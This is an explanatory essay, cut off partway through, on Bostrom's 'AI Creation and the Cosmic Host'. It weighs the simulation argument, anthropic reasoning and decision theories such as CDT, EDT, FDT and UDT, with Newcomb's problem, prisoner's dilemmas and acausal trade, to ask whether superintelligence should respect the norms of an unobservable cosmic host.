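# Should agents follow the norms of a cosmic host they cannot observe?

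## The cosmic host and the decision theories involved

A cosmic host is an entity, or a set of entities, whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, across this universe and anything else that exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, suggests that the members might be civilisations that span galaxies, the operators of computer simulations in which beings like us live, superintelligent machines (those with intellects far beyond human ability in nearly every field), or a god or gods. Humanity has no known contact with a cosmic host. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that one probably exists and may have norms. If it does, Bostrom thinks, humans have reason to respect those norms and to build any superintelligence so that it respects them too.

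The paper is a draft, version 0.5, written as a sixteen-page outline in nested bullet points, many of which state a step in a line or two without defending it. Bostrom says at the end that he has not tried to cover every factor needed for an overall judgement. He had introduced the host two years earlier as part of a theory of morality in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), another draft in note form. On that theory, law, custom and morality are broadly the same sort of thing, and the communities that sustain them nest inside one another. A profession, for example, has its own norms and belongs to a civilisation with wider ones, and the norms of a cosmic host, if there is one, would sit at the top. This explains why Bostrom moves so easily from the rules of a club to rules for the cosmos. The move will seem less natural to a reader who thinks that moral truth does not depend on what any community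 supports, though the 2024 paper has an argument for that reader as well.

### Bostrom's chain of argument

The first step in the argument is that a cosmic host exists. Bostrom thinks this is likely because a host could exist in several ways, including through simulation, an infinite universe or a deity, so someone who rejects one of these can still accept another.

He then claims only that the host *may* have norms, meaning standards of conduct that its members support or hold one another to. The host he describes could range from members in open conflict, through members who pursue unrelated ends, to a single will. Cohesion could arise because advanced civilisations come to want the same things as they mature, or because members who want different things coordinate. Members who meet could develop norms much as human groups have, while those who never meet could each model what the others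 would choose and base their own choices on that. The 2022 draft lists more routes to coordination. A civilisation might mind the disapproval of others, even others who never learn of the particular act. It might be unsure whether it lives inside someone else's simulation, or some supernatural level of reality might control the lower ones. The last item on the list is "evidential or other decision theoretic forms of coordination", which Bostrom leaves unexplained and which much of the later debate concerns.

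Bostrom distinguishes prudential from moral reasons to follow the host's norms. A prudential reason rests on an agent's own interests or goals, and humanity has one if the host can affect people, or things they care about, depending on how people act. The effect can be indirect. In the earlier draft, Bostrom pictures a worker whom only a junior manager can reward or punish. The worker still benefits from knowing what the senior manager wants, because the senior manager can affect the junior one. Bostrom offers three possible grounds for moral reasons: the host's norms might be part of what morality consists in, they might deserve deference as house rules deserve it from a guest, or the host might know more about right and wrong. The distinction matters for machines in particular, because a capable agent with any goals at all will act on a prudential reason once it sees it, whereas only an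 agent with moral motives will act on a moral one.

Bostrom concludes that humanity should aim for superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen. He compares this to raising a child, whom parents want both to do well and to respect the norms of the community it will join. A good cosmic citizen cooperates broadly, contributes to the host's order as its own power grows, and does not force its preferences on others. It may keep some of its resources for its own purposes, and it may have some say in what the norms should be, but it does not get to decide how large a say. Bostrom imagines schemes that allot votes by person, by civilisation or by joule of free energy, and holds that humanity should not insist on the one it finds fairest.

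He also argues that the host may want superintelligence built, and may dislike delays that make it more likely that nobody ever builds it. Those claims about timing depend on every tentative step earlier in the argument, and on further premises about what the host wants.

### The assumptions beneath it

An outline leaves a good deal unsaid. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a March 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, reconstructs the premises as a ladder in which each rung depends on the ones below it. From the bottom up:

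- **Rationality.** Some version of rationality is a useful starting point for thinking about superintelligence and alien civilisations.
- **Coordination.** At least some such civilisations can coordinate at scale, including acausally, that is, without either one's choice causing the other's.
- **Preferences.** They have stable preferences about the cosmos at large.
- **Normativity.** Some of these preferences bind humanity morally, or give it prudential reason to comply.
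- **Discoverability.** A superintelligence could find out what the preferences are.

That makes five rungs, but the essay's cross-references number them from 0 to 5, which would make six. Its discussion of rationality belongs to rung 0 and its research agenda on discovering the norms belongs to rung 5, so a rung was probably left out between them. A likely candidate is the existence of other advanced civilisations, which the essay lists as a premise elsewhere and which Bostrom's argument needs.

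If, for illustration, each of the ladder's five rungs has an 80 percent chance of holding given the rungs below it, the probability that all five hold is about one third. If each has a 50 percent chance, the probability is about 3 percent. Adding a sixth rung would lower it further.

The most basic premise, that the members of a cosmic host are rational, is less secure than it looks. Bostrom never states it, and *What can we say about the cosmic host* infers it from his talk of preferences and of agents who model one another. On Earth, slime moulds and octopuses show another kind of competence, coping well through habits and simple rules that fit their surroundings. An alien civilisation might be formidable in a similar way while doing little that resembles reasoning about how others reason. Coordination by mutual modelling would then fail, however many such civilisations there were.

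The ladder also suits a host made up of many separate civilisations better than other kinds, and the essay sets simulations and the multiverse aside when it works out how norms might form. A lone simulator has nobody to coordinate with. If it rewards or punishes the beings in its simulation, they have a prudential reason to comply whether or not the second rung holds. But its wishes may not be norms at all. The essay reserves that word for standards that several agents expect one another to keep, and counts a rule that survives only because a stronger party can easily impose it as domination. On that usage, a single powerful simulator gives humanity a motive to obey but no norm to respect, which would weaken Bostrom's moral case but not the prudential one.

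If a host is made up of many civilisations, its norms depend almost entirely on how those civilisations coordinate. The essay distinguishes norms that grow from direct contact, norms that a stronger civilisation spreads by influence beyond the region it controls, and norms that arise because distant civilisations make correlated choices. It rates correlation the most speculative, since very different civilisations might follow different decision theories and so model one another badly. Philosophers were already arguing in the 1960s about whether correlation can give anyone a reason to act, in connection with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

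### Newcomb's problem

A decision theory is a rule for ranking the acts open to an agent. The standard case for telling such rules apart is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

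Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects are best in expectation. In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. Whatever that box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so CDT recommends taking both.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value, counting the act itself as evidence about the outcome. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, a player who takes only the opaque box should expect 1,000,000*p* dollars, and a player who takes both should expect 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*) dollars. The first amount is larger whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

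Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, also recommends taking only the opaque box, but for a different reason. Under FDT, an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and chooses as if setting that output everywhere the procedure runs. An accurate predictor must have run the procedure, or something equivalent, in its model of the player. FDT differs from EDT when a correlation has some other source. Suppose that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, so EDT advises against it, at least on a simple reading that its defenders dispute. FDT and CDT give no reason to abstain, because whether smokers have the gene does not depend on how they decide. Similarly, two distant civilisations might behave alike because both evolved under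 scarcity, or because both reason the same way about the problem they face, and FDT gives weight only to the shared reasoning.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the policy that was best before the agent made its observations. In a variant of the puzzle, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it foresees that the player, on seeing the million, will still leave the $1,000. If the player sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, because the player already knows what they contain. UDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because only agents with that policy find the large box full. FDT, as its proponents apply it, gives the same answer.

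Bostrom worries that some prudential reasons for following norms may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty that a later, better-informed humanity might no longer have. A CDT or EDT agent would drop such a reason once the uncertainty was resolved, but a UDT agent might keep it if following the norms was the best policy from behind the veil of ignorance.

### A prisoner's dilemma between similar agents

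The prisoner's dilemma raises the same issue as Newcomb's problem without needing an uncannily accurate predictor. It requires only two agents who resemble each other. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without contacting the other, and each cares only about its own payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

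An agent following CDT defects. Defecting earns it 2 more than cooperating if the other agent cooperates (5 against 3), and 1 more if the other defects (1 against 0). Its choice has no effect on the other agent's, so this holds however closely the two resemble each other.

An EDT agent treats its resemblance to the other agent as evidence of what the other will do. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*q*, since it yields 3 if the other agent also cooperates and 0 otherwise. Defecting yields 1 if the other agent also defects and 5 otherwise, so its expected payoff is *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. The EDT agent therefore cooperates when 3*q* exceeds 5 − 4*q*, which happens when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. At *q* = 0.9, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.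 At *q* = 0.6, the payoffs are 1.8 and 2.6, so the EDT agent defects, as a CDT agent would.

EDT's recommendation depends on how much an agent's own choice changes what it should expect of the other agent, so frequent agreement is not enough to favour cooperating. An agent that tosses a coin will match any choice half the time, so a *q* of one half can mean that the two choices are unconnected. Suppose instead that the other agent cooperates with probability 0.95 if this one does and 0.90 if this one does not. Two such agents would usually both cooperate, yet the expected payoff is 2.85 for cooperating and 4.6 for defecting. Between strangers, the difference in probability may be small even if they behave much alike.

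An FDT agent's choice depends on the probability *r* that the other agent runs the same decision procedure. If the other agent otherwise tosses a coin, the FDT agent cooperates when *r* is above 3/7. In this set-up, an *r* of 3/7 produces a *q* of exactly 5/7, so FDT and EDT agree. They differ when the agents' choices match for some reason other than shared reasoning. UDT gives the same answer as FDT here because there is no observation to set aside.

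Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, argued for cooperation on similar grounds in *Scientific American* in 1983, calling the idea superrationality. He reasoned that if a symmetrical problem has a single rational answer, all rational players will find it. They will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and since universal cooperation pays better, a rational player cooperates. He tested the idea on twenty acquaintances, using the payoffs above in dollars, with each person making one choice that counted against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. These clever people did not converge on one answer, which should lower our confidence that civilisations with separate origins would. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends the reasoning to distant agents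 with other values, and the correlations it relies on may be weaker still.

A reader who accepts causal decision theory (CDT) can reject any cooperation that rests on correlation alone. But the host could still matter to a CDT agent, because the agent would have a causal reason to care what a simulator wants if that simulator could reward or punish it.

Whether Bostrom is right depends on whether a host exists, how an act here could matter to it, what an agent would gain by cooperating, and what the host would want. It also depends on how to treat hosts that want opposite things, make threats or are very improbable, and on whether any host's norms are morally binding. The answers affect which policy to choose, including for AI systems, and experiments have begun to test whether AI models can be led to reason this way.

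## Judging whether a host exists

Bostrom thinks a cosmic host could exist in several ways, which would produce very different hosts. A simulator could affect every part of our world, while a civilisation in a remote region of an infinite universe could never affect us. How likely a host is to exist is therefore a separate question from how much power it has over us, and the possibility with the best physical evidence involves the most distant host.

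### The simulation argument

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom considered ancestor simulations, computer simulations of a civilisation's own past, or variations on it, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. Suppose a fraction *f* of civilisations at our level go on to run such simulations, and each runs an average of *N* histories. If all histories contain about the same number of people, there are *fN* simulated histories for every unsimulated one, so the simulated share of people with experiences like ours is *fN*/(*fN* + 1). With *f* = 0.001 and *N* = 1,000,000, *fN* is 1,000 and the share is about 99.9 percent. With the same *N*, the share would fall below half only if fewer than one civilisation in a million ran simulations.

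Bostrom concluded only that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our level die out before they can run ancestor simulations, almost none of those that could run them want to, or we are almost certainly in one. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible traces of alien technology, leaves out the first two when it summarises him. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom says there is no very strong evidence for or against any of the three and that each deserves some non-negligible probability. He doesn't give a number there, partly because a number could look more precise than it is. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, says that in 2005 Bostrom defended a probability of around 20 percent that we are in a simulation.

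*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) also corrected a mistake in the 2003 formula. The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations have had about as many people as those that never do. Suppose one civilisation has 100 billion people before it runs 1,000 simulations of its history, and another has a million times as many people and runs none. The formula gives a simulated share of 99.8 percent, but the true share is about 0.1 percent.

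Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two ways to fix the simulation argument. The first is to assume that civilisations that never run simulations do not have astronomically larger populations than those that do. Even a population a million times larger would require the civilisations that never simulate to last some 100 million years with 20 billion people alive at a time. A mature civilisation could also run far more than 1,000 simulations. On Bostrom's estimates, a single planet's computing power could simulate a million human histories in a second. The second fix is to compare only people at the same point in history. Each history has exactly one person whose birth was, say, the billionth closest to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Counting those people is the same as counting histories, so the size of the rest of the population does not matter.

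### Objections to the simulation argument

The formula in Bostrom's simulation argument counts conscious people, so if simulated people have no experiences, anyone who has experiences is not in a simulation. A common objection holds that a simulated mind is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that describing a process from outside differs from realising its structure in a machine's own working parts. It adds that critics who think consciousness depends on biology or some other physical feature must specify the missing structure, which a simulation would then have to include. The paper does not claim that every simulation is conscious. Its answer also does not secure the large numbers in Bostrom's argument, because building something like living tissue for each mind might take too many resources to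 repeat a million times.

A more sweeping objection comes from physics. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of our universe must include truths that no algorithm can establish. It concludes that no computer could reproduce the universe, so the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) answers that undecidability limits what we can prove about a system, but an ordinary computer may be able to run that system step by step. Ruling out a simulation would require showing that nature performs computations an ordinary computer can't, which nobody has done. This reply seems right to me but incomplete, because an ancestor simulation need only give its inhabitants the experience of our physics, and the simulators may live under different physical laws.

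*The Search for Technosignatures* lists possible direct evidence that we live in a simulation, such as the limits of a finite computational grid or rounding errors in the laws of nature. Failing to find them would be only weak evidence against a simulation, since a simulator could avoid or hide such flaws.

Jonathan Birch, in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, objects to the reasoning behind Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom trusts what science tells us about the physical limits of computers, yet he treats us as lacking good evidence about what we ourselves are made of. Both kinds of evidence come from the same observed world. Birch sees no good reason to accept one and doubt the other, and so no good reason to believe the argument's conclusion.

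Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, finds a related fault in the simulation argument but thinks that a better argument survives it. The simulation argument often assumes that we know the world contains a few unsimulated people and many simulated ones, but cannot tell which of them we are. Carlsmith replies that we usually could tell. If a future government permits only simulations of squid-people, a human who looks at her arms knows that she is not in one of them. Ancestor simulations would contain errors too, and presumably none would reproduce the exact books on Carlsmith's shelf, so if his ordinary picture of the world is right, those books show that he is not simulated.

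He thinks this escape is too easy, and turns to prior probabilities, which we should assign before seeing any evidence. Suppose we know only that the world contains one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and that a man in one of them sees a particular shelf of books. He would be equally likely to see that shelf in any of the ten, so seeing it doesn't help him work out which one he is in, and his chance of being in the unsimulated century is one in ten. This partly answers Birch, because the priors are a reason to doubt where we are while keeping much of our general picture of the world.

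If we accept the better argument, a human who expects her civilisation to simulate only squid-people must consider that another species may be simulating humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid-people. Carlsmith extends this to a world where simulations seem to need impossibly large resources, everyone agrees to ban them and an asteroid is about to kill us all. Some vast civilisation could be running a billion billion simulations of worlds with exactly that evidence. Unless our prior for such a civilisation is less than a billion-billionth of our prior for the world being as it appears, the number of simulations outweighs everything we observe. We can avoid this by giving worlds with more observers a much lower prior, but the argument does not determine how much lower, and Carlsmith remains wary of the argument.

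In *Simulation expectation* (2021), Teruji Thomas goes further than Bostrom and argues that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not. On Carlsmith's reconstruction, the argument compares three possibilities: we are unsimulated and will create many simulations, we are in one of many simulations, or we are unsimulated and will not create many. Suppose the first starts at 1 percent and the third at 99 percent. If there would be a million simulations, the second must be a million times as probable as the first, which makes it over 99.9 percent likely. Carlsmith objects that we don't have to keep the ratio between the first and third fixed, so we can lower the first almost to zero and leave the third largely intact.

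The simulation argument gives us good reason not to be confident both that we are unsimulated and that simulated people like us vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. It does not establish how many civilisations run simulations, and I see no way to derive a high probability of a simulator from it without guessing how many do.

A simulator would have more direct access to us than any other kind of host, but it might not be benevolent or belong to a community of hosts. *Our Reality*, a forum post, imagines our world as one of many simulations run by a resource-seeking superintelligence to learn what kinds of superintelligence tend to be built by evolved life. To save computing power, it fakes most of the cosmos and perhaps many of the people. That host would be interested in what we build, but it would hardly have anything we would recognise as a community's norms.

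### A very large universe and other universes

The case for distant civilisations needs no assumption about simulations. Bostrom points out that space is infinite if it is open or flat, looks broadly the same everywhere, and does not loop back on itself. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many very advanced civilisations if each region has some fixed chance of producing one. Astronomers measure the curvature of space as close to zero, which fits an infinite universe but also a finite one too large for its curvature to be detected.

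A host might exist even if the universe is finite. Suppose the chance of an advanced civilisation arising in a volume the size of our observable universe is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. If the whole universe contains 10<sup>25</sup> such volumes, we should expect about 100,000 advanced civilisations, almost all of them permanently out of one another's reach. Bostrom doubts that the observable universe contains any besides ours.

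Certain versions of cosmic inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast at the beginning, predict a vast or infinite number of other universes. String theory seems to allow a huge variety of universes with different physical laws. Both ideas are more speculative than the idea that our own universe is large, and the case for a host doesn't depend on either if our universe is large enough.

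This route makes it very probable that powerful beings exist, but doubtful that they form a host. If each civilisation controls its own small region and has no influence elsewhere, nobody's preferences dominate at the largest scale. To call them a host, we have to assume that they coordinate, or at least that their preferences overlap.

### Counting observers

Anthropic reasoning, which draws inferences from our existence and where we find ourselves, may further raise the probability of a host. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Supporters of SIA reason that a world with more people like us has more opportunities to produce someone with our observations. If we initially give a large universe a one-in-a-million chance, but it would hold a trillion times as many observers as a small one, then under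 SIA the large universe becomes about a million times as probable as the small one.

Many philosophers reject SIA because it can outweigh experimental evidence. If two theories fit the data equally well and one implies a trillion times as many observers, a follower of SIA should favour that theory at a trillion to one before anyone runs an experiment, and should remain almost as confident if the experiment then supports the other theory. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist, and do not consider a universe more likely merely because it has more observers. SIA also stops giving clear answers when the hypotheses contain infinitely many observers. Even someone who accepts SIA can conclude from it only that there are probably many observers, not that any of them are powerful or care about us.

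Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, counting can change the probability of a host without changing the expected amount of host. Every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, and each branch has a weight that corresponds to the outcome's probability. Bostrom imagines an even quantum coin toss that decides whether a simulator arises. If it does, suppose it runs 999 copies of an otherwise unsimulated history.

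If only one outcome occurs and we reject SIA, our chance of being in a simulation is about 50 percent. If both occur, the unsimulated histories have a total weight of 1 and the simulated ones a total weight of 499.5, so our chance is about 99.8 percent. Yet the expected number of simulated histories is 499.5 either way. Bostrom therefore thinks many-worlds may leave the expected amount of cosmic host unchanged. Someone who cares about totals across reality might have no reason to act differently, while someone who cares especially about their own branch might have one.

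### Gods and future superintelligences

A powerful enough god would be a host by definition. The evidence for such a god is whatever supports the religion in question, and Bostrom adds none. But a single deity would avoid the problem of coordination, and in many religions it cares a great deal about what people do.

In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), Lincoln Cannon thinks that Bostrom has in effect argued for God. Cannon is religious and a transhumanist, meaning he hopes technology will help humans become more than human, and he draws many of his parallels from Mormon teaching. He uses "God" for anything that functions as one, and regards this host as entirely natural. Cannon says that in Joseph Smith's account of creation, the gods saw that they were more intelligent than others and made laws so that the others could become like them. This is close to Bostrom's picture of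 an established host that welcomes good citizens.

Cannon argues that sceptics cannot coherently trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists, because if beings like us tend to become creators of worlds, we probably live in a created one. This argument has some force against a transhumanist who expects humanity to create great numbers of worlds like ours. It has much less against one who merely hopes for a superhuman future, or who expects our successors to have little interest in simulating the twenty-first century. Cannon's God is also a natural being, so his argument largely restates the simulation argument and adds little support for a supernatural host.

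Finally, humans might create a host by building superintelligence. Bostrom notes that this is the only case in which the host's existence depends on what we do, and that we may already live in the presence of a host we will later create. The superintelligence would count as a host only if nothing greater existed elsewhere. Its wishes would be a poor guide to building it, since different designs would produce different wishes.

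### Which civilisations would want influence

For many civilisations to form a host with norms that concern us, some of them must care about places they do not control. Astrobiologists and others who ask why we see no aliens have described several kinds of advanced civilisation, and most of these seem unlikely to join such a host.

Expansionist civilisations are the best candidates for a cosmic host. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that expansion is hard to suppress, because even if most of a civilisation opposes it, a splinter group can launch a colonising mission once doing so takes few enough resources. A dominant society may then expand to keep rivals away from resources. Such civilisations would care what happens beyond their borders, though they might see a newcomer mainly as competition.

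Some civilisations may stay quiet. Stanisław Lem suggested in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) that civilisations grow until they are overloaded with information and complexity, then withdraw into an environment they have made for themselves. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argue that limits on energy and materials, and the difficulty of coordinating across light years, prevent exponential growth through space. A quiet civilisation might be very capable and still have no policy towards anyone else.

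According to the "dark forest" hypothesis, civilisations hide because contact tends to end in large-scale conflict. Hiding civilisations would care intensely about what others do, but would avoid the communication that usually produces shared rules. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2018 that some civilisations lie dormant for billions of years, until the universe is colder and they can compute more efficiently. Until then, these civilisations might do little but guard their resources, and when they wake they could disagree with the norms that formed while they slept.

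Concern for others can also be a reason to leave them alone. In John Smart's "transcension hypothesis", advanced civilisations move inward, into ever denser and more efficient forms of computation. They would not send messages, because a message could make younger civilisations more alike and destroy a diversity that Smart values. Such a civilisation might strongly prefer that we develop without its guidance.

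A host could still form if only a minority of civilisations want influence, since those that stay at home would not compete with them. An expansionist host is therefore more likely than one would expect from simply counting civilisations. But there is also less reason to think such a host would represent advanced civilisations in general.

The expansionists might still fail to agree. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so detailed treaties would be hard to negotiate and almost impossible to police. Simple rules that stay stable for a very long time seem more feasible. Even civilisations in conflict might accept such rules. Bostrom points out that two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Civilisations that can never exchange signals could coordinate only by arriving at the same norms independently or by modelling each other.

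### Putting numbers on the chain

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 0.9 that a host exists, 0.3 that it is coherent enough to have norms, 0.5 that it cares what happens here, and 0.2 that we could discover its norms. The probability that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.027, or about one in 37. A reader could agree with Bostrom that a host probably exists and still think it very unlikely that the host has norms that concern us and that we could discover.

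As with the ladder of assumptions, each figure must assume that the earlier steps hold. A host that has agreed on norms may be more likely than most to care whether newcomers keep them, and if it cares, it has a motive to favour norms that outsiders can work out. If these links raise the last two figures to 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.108, four times as high. The last figure also depends on who is trying to discover the norms, because Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better at this than we are.

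A single chain also averages over hosts that have little in common, so the table below, whose numbers are also invented, separates two kinds of host. It treats them as mutually exclusive for simplicity and counts a lone simulator's wishes as norms.

| Kind of host | Exists | Coherent | Cares about us | Discoverable | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0216 |
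| Distant civilisations | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0084 |

The total chance of a host with discoverable norms that concern us is 3 percent, close to the earlier answer, but simulators now account for over two-thirds of it despite being the less probable kind of host. Someone persuaded by the objections to the simulation argument might cut the probability of a simulator from 20 percent to 2 percent. They would still think it 72 percent likely that a host exists, but the chance of one with discoverable norms that concern us would fall by almost two-thirds, to about 1 percent.

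## Finding how an act could matter to the host

A cosmic host gives us a prudential reason to respect its norms only if our conduct affects what the host does, or is at least evidence about it. This could happen in four ways. The host might observe us and respond, as a simulator or a god could. It might have no contact with us now but meet us or our successors later, and treat us according to our record. It might never meet us, but model us from afar and act on its predictions. Or it might have no model of us, and our choice might only be correlated with choices elsewhere.

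| How an act could matter | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host observes us and responds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The host meets us later and judges the record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The host has already acted on a model of us | No | Yes, until we learn what it did | Yes, if the model runs our decision procedure | As FDT, even after we learn what it did |
| Our choice is only correlated with choices elsewhere | No | Yes | Only where the reasoning is shared | As FDT |

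Suppose that complying with a norm loses us 1 unit of value, that the host's favour gains us 100, and that we assign a probability of 0.1 to there being a host that rewards compliance. If the host sees what we do before deciding whether to reward us, complying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9. If there is only an even chance that the host ever meets us, complying is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 4. Every decision theory gives these values.

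Now suppose the host has already acted on a model that predicts us correctly 60 percent of the time, whichever choice we make. If the host exists, we should expect its favour with probability 0.6 if we comply and 0.4 if we don't. Under EDT, complying is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 1. Under CDT it is worth −1, because complying can't change what the host has already done and we still lose 1 by doing it. EDT favours compliance only if the model is more than 55 percent accurate.

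As in the prisoner's dilemma, the host's prediction can often match our act without giving us a reason to comply. If 60 percent of civilisations comply, a host that expects compliance from everyone will also be right 60 percent of the time, but EDT would then value compliance at −1. Under FDT, complying is worth 1 if the host's model reproduces our reasoning in a fifth of cases and its prediction is a coin toss in the rest. It is worth −1 if the model is equally accurate but relies only on our evolutionary history.

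### Hosts that watch, and hosts we meet later

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) reasons from ordinary cause and effect. He advises people to base their decisions on a weighted average over the worlds they might inhabit. Anyone who gives some probability to being in a simulation should therefore weight the effects their acts would have inside one by that probability. Hanson guesses at the simulators' motives by asking why people today make simulations, and concludes that most simulations are probably made for entertainment.

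One of Hanson's examples is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one visitor from the future can attend. The simulation might cover a single building for a single night and end early if the visitor gets bored. A simulated guest who wanted to go on living would have reason to keep everyone amused and discourage people from leaving, and little reason to save for retirement. Hanson argues that even people who know nothing so specific about their situation should live more for today, because many simulations may end early, and care less about distant people, because some of them may be crude fakes. They should also be entertaining, and keep the famous people around them happy in case a simulator is playing one of those people.

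Only one of Hanson's suggestions looks like a cosmic norm. He says that if our descendants like to play a "moral God" who punishes and rewards simulated people, we might do well to live lives they would praise. Someone who followed the rest of his advice would be a rather poor cosmic citizen. *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001), a mailing-list post from the same year, quotes Hal Finney's objection that such speculations depend heavily on what the people running the simulation want. Hanson's averaging over possible motives helps only if the likely ones mostly favour the same conduct.

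A host that watches us may also choose not to respond. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it. They might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy and still hope the child chooses the farm. A simulator might hold back for similar reasons, or because interference would spoil the purpose of the simulation.

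A host could come to judge our record if such restraint ends. On some religious views, God has more control over a soul's fate after death. Bostrom also mentions a civilisation that makes physical contact with a more advanced one, and a civilisation that builds a superintelligence which joins the host and brings its makers within the host's reach. In each case, conduct now creates a record that causes better or worse treatment later, so a CDT agent has the same reason to care as anyone else.

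Whether a host would bother to judge the record is less clear, since rewarding past conduct cannot change it. The host might value justice, or want other newcomers to learn that good behaviour is rewarded. It might also treat the record as evidence of how we will behave as neighbours, but that evidence could be out of date. If the host's first contact is with a superintelligence that humans built long before, it can learn more by examining the superintelligence than by studying twenty-first-century humans. The rewards would also go mostly to our successors, so they give people alive today a reason to follow the host's norms only if those people care about their successors or expect to survive in some form themselves.

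### Hosts that have already acted

A host that can never reach us might still influence us. Bostrom suggests that the host controls places we care about and decides what to do there according to its model of how we act here. For example, people who care about suffering anywhere might hope that a distant civilisation will treat its own animals well. If that civilisation treats them well only when it predicts that we respect its wishes, those people have some reason to respect those wishes, provided they accept a decision theory other than CDT. People who care only about events on Earth have no such reason.

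CDT can also favour compliance if the host's model is detailed enough for the people inside it to have experiences. A person in the model sees what we see and cannot tell that she is in a model, but her compliance causes the host's decision. A CDT agent who assigns a probability of 0.05 to being in such a model, and who cares about what the original civilisation receives, values compliance at 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) also finds that, among identical copies, an EDT agent who uses the self-sampling assumption generally makes the same decisions as a CDT agent who uses the self-indication assumption.

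The CDT agent in this example complies only because she doesn't know which person she is. If she learned she was the original, complying would be worth −1 to her.

An EDT agent loses her reason to comply if she learns that the host exists and has already granted its favour, just as she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem when she can see the million.

UDT, by contrast, can recommend complying even when the agent already has the host's favour and cannot lose it. Suppose the host grants its favour to agents who, according to its model, will comply on discovering that they have received it. Suppose also that the favour is worth 100 and complying reduces the agent's payoff by 1. If the host exists and its model is right 60 percent of the time, agents with a policy of complying receive an average of 0.6 × (100 − 1) = 59.4, while agents who would take the favour and not comply receive 0.4 × 100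 = 40. UDT therefore recommends complying, and so does FDT if the model gets its accuracy by running the agent's decision procedure. An agent who discovers that the host has refused its favour need not comply, since the host predicted only what the agent would do on discovering that it had received the favour.

Critics of UDT object that the agent gives something up to get what it already has. Defenders reply that agents who would refuse to do so are less likely to have it. They disagree about whether rationality applies to single acts or to whole policies, and I don't think the example settles it.

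An EDT agent who expects the discovery can do nearly as well as a UDT agent by binding herself in advance. Armstrong lists several ways to do this, such as putting money in escrow, making a public commitment or rewiring one's own motives. Before the discovery, her decision to commit is evidence that the host predicted compliance, so EDT recommends committing if she wouldn't have to give up too much. Unlike a UDT agent, though, she has to think of committing before the discovery. This matters if a superintelligence might learn a great deal about possible hosts soon after humans build it. If it followed EDT and had made no commitment, it might stop complying just as it became able to do what the host wanted.

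### Mutual modelling and acausal trade

In the examples so far, a powerful host models us and we only react. Two civilisations of similar ability could each model the other, which makes acausal trade possible. Suppose one civilisation loves music and another loves forests. The music lovers infer from physics and evolution that forest lovers probably exist somewhere, and that some of them would compose music for anyone who would plant forests in return. They set aside a little land for forests. The forest lovers reason the same way and compose some music. Neither hears from the other, but if both have reasoned correctly, each gets more of what it wants.

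The music lovers' decision depends on what the forest lovers will do, which depends on what the forest lovers predict about the music lovers. If each tries to simulate the other in full, each simulation must contain another simulation, and the process never ends.

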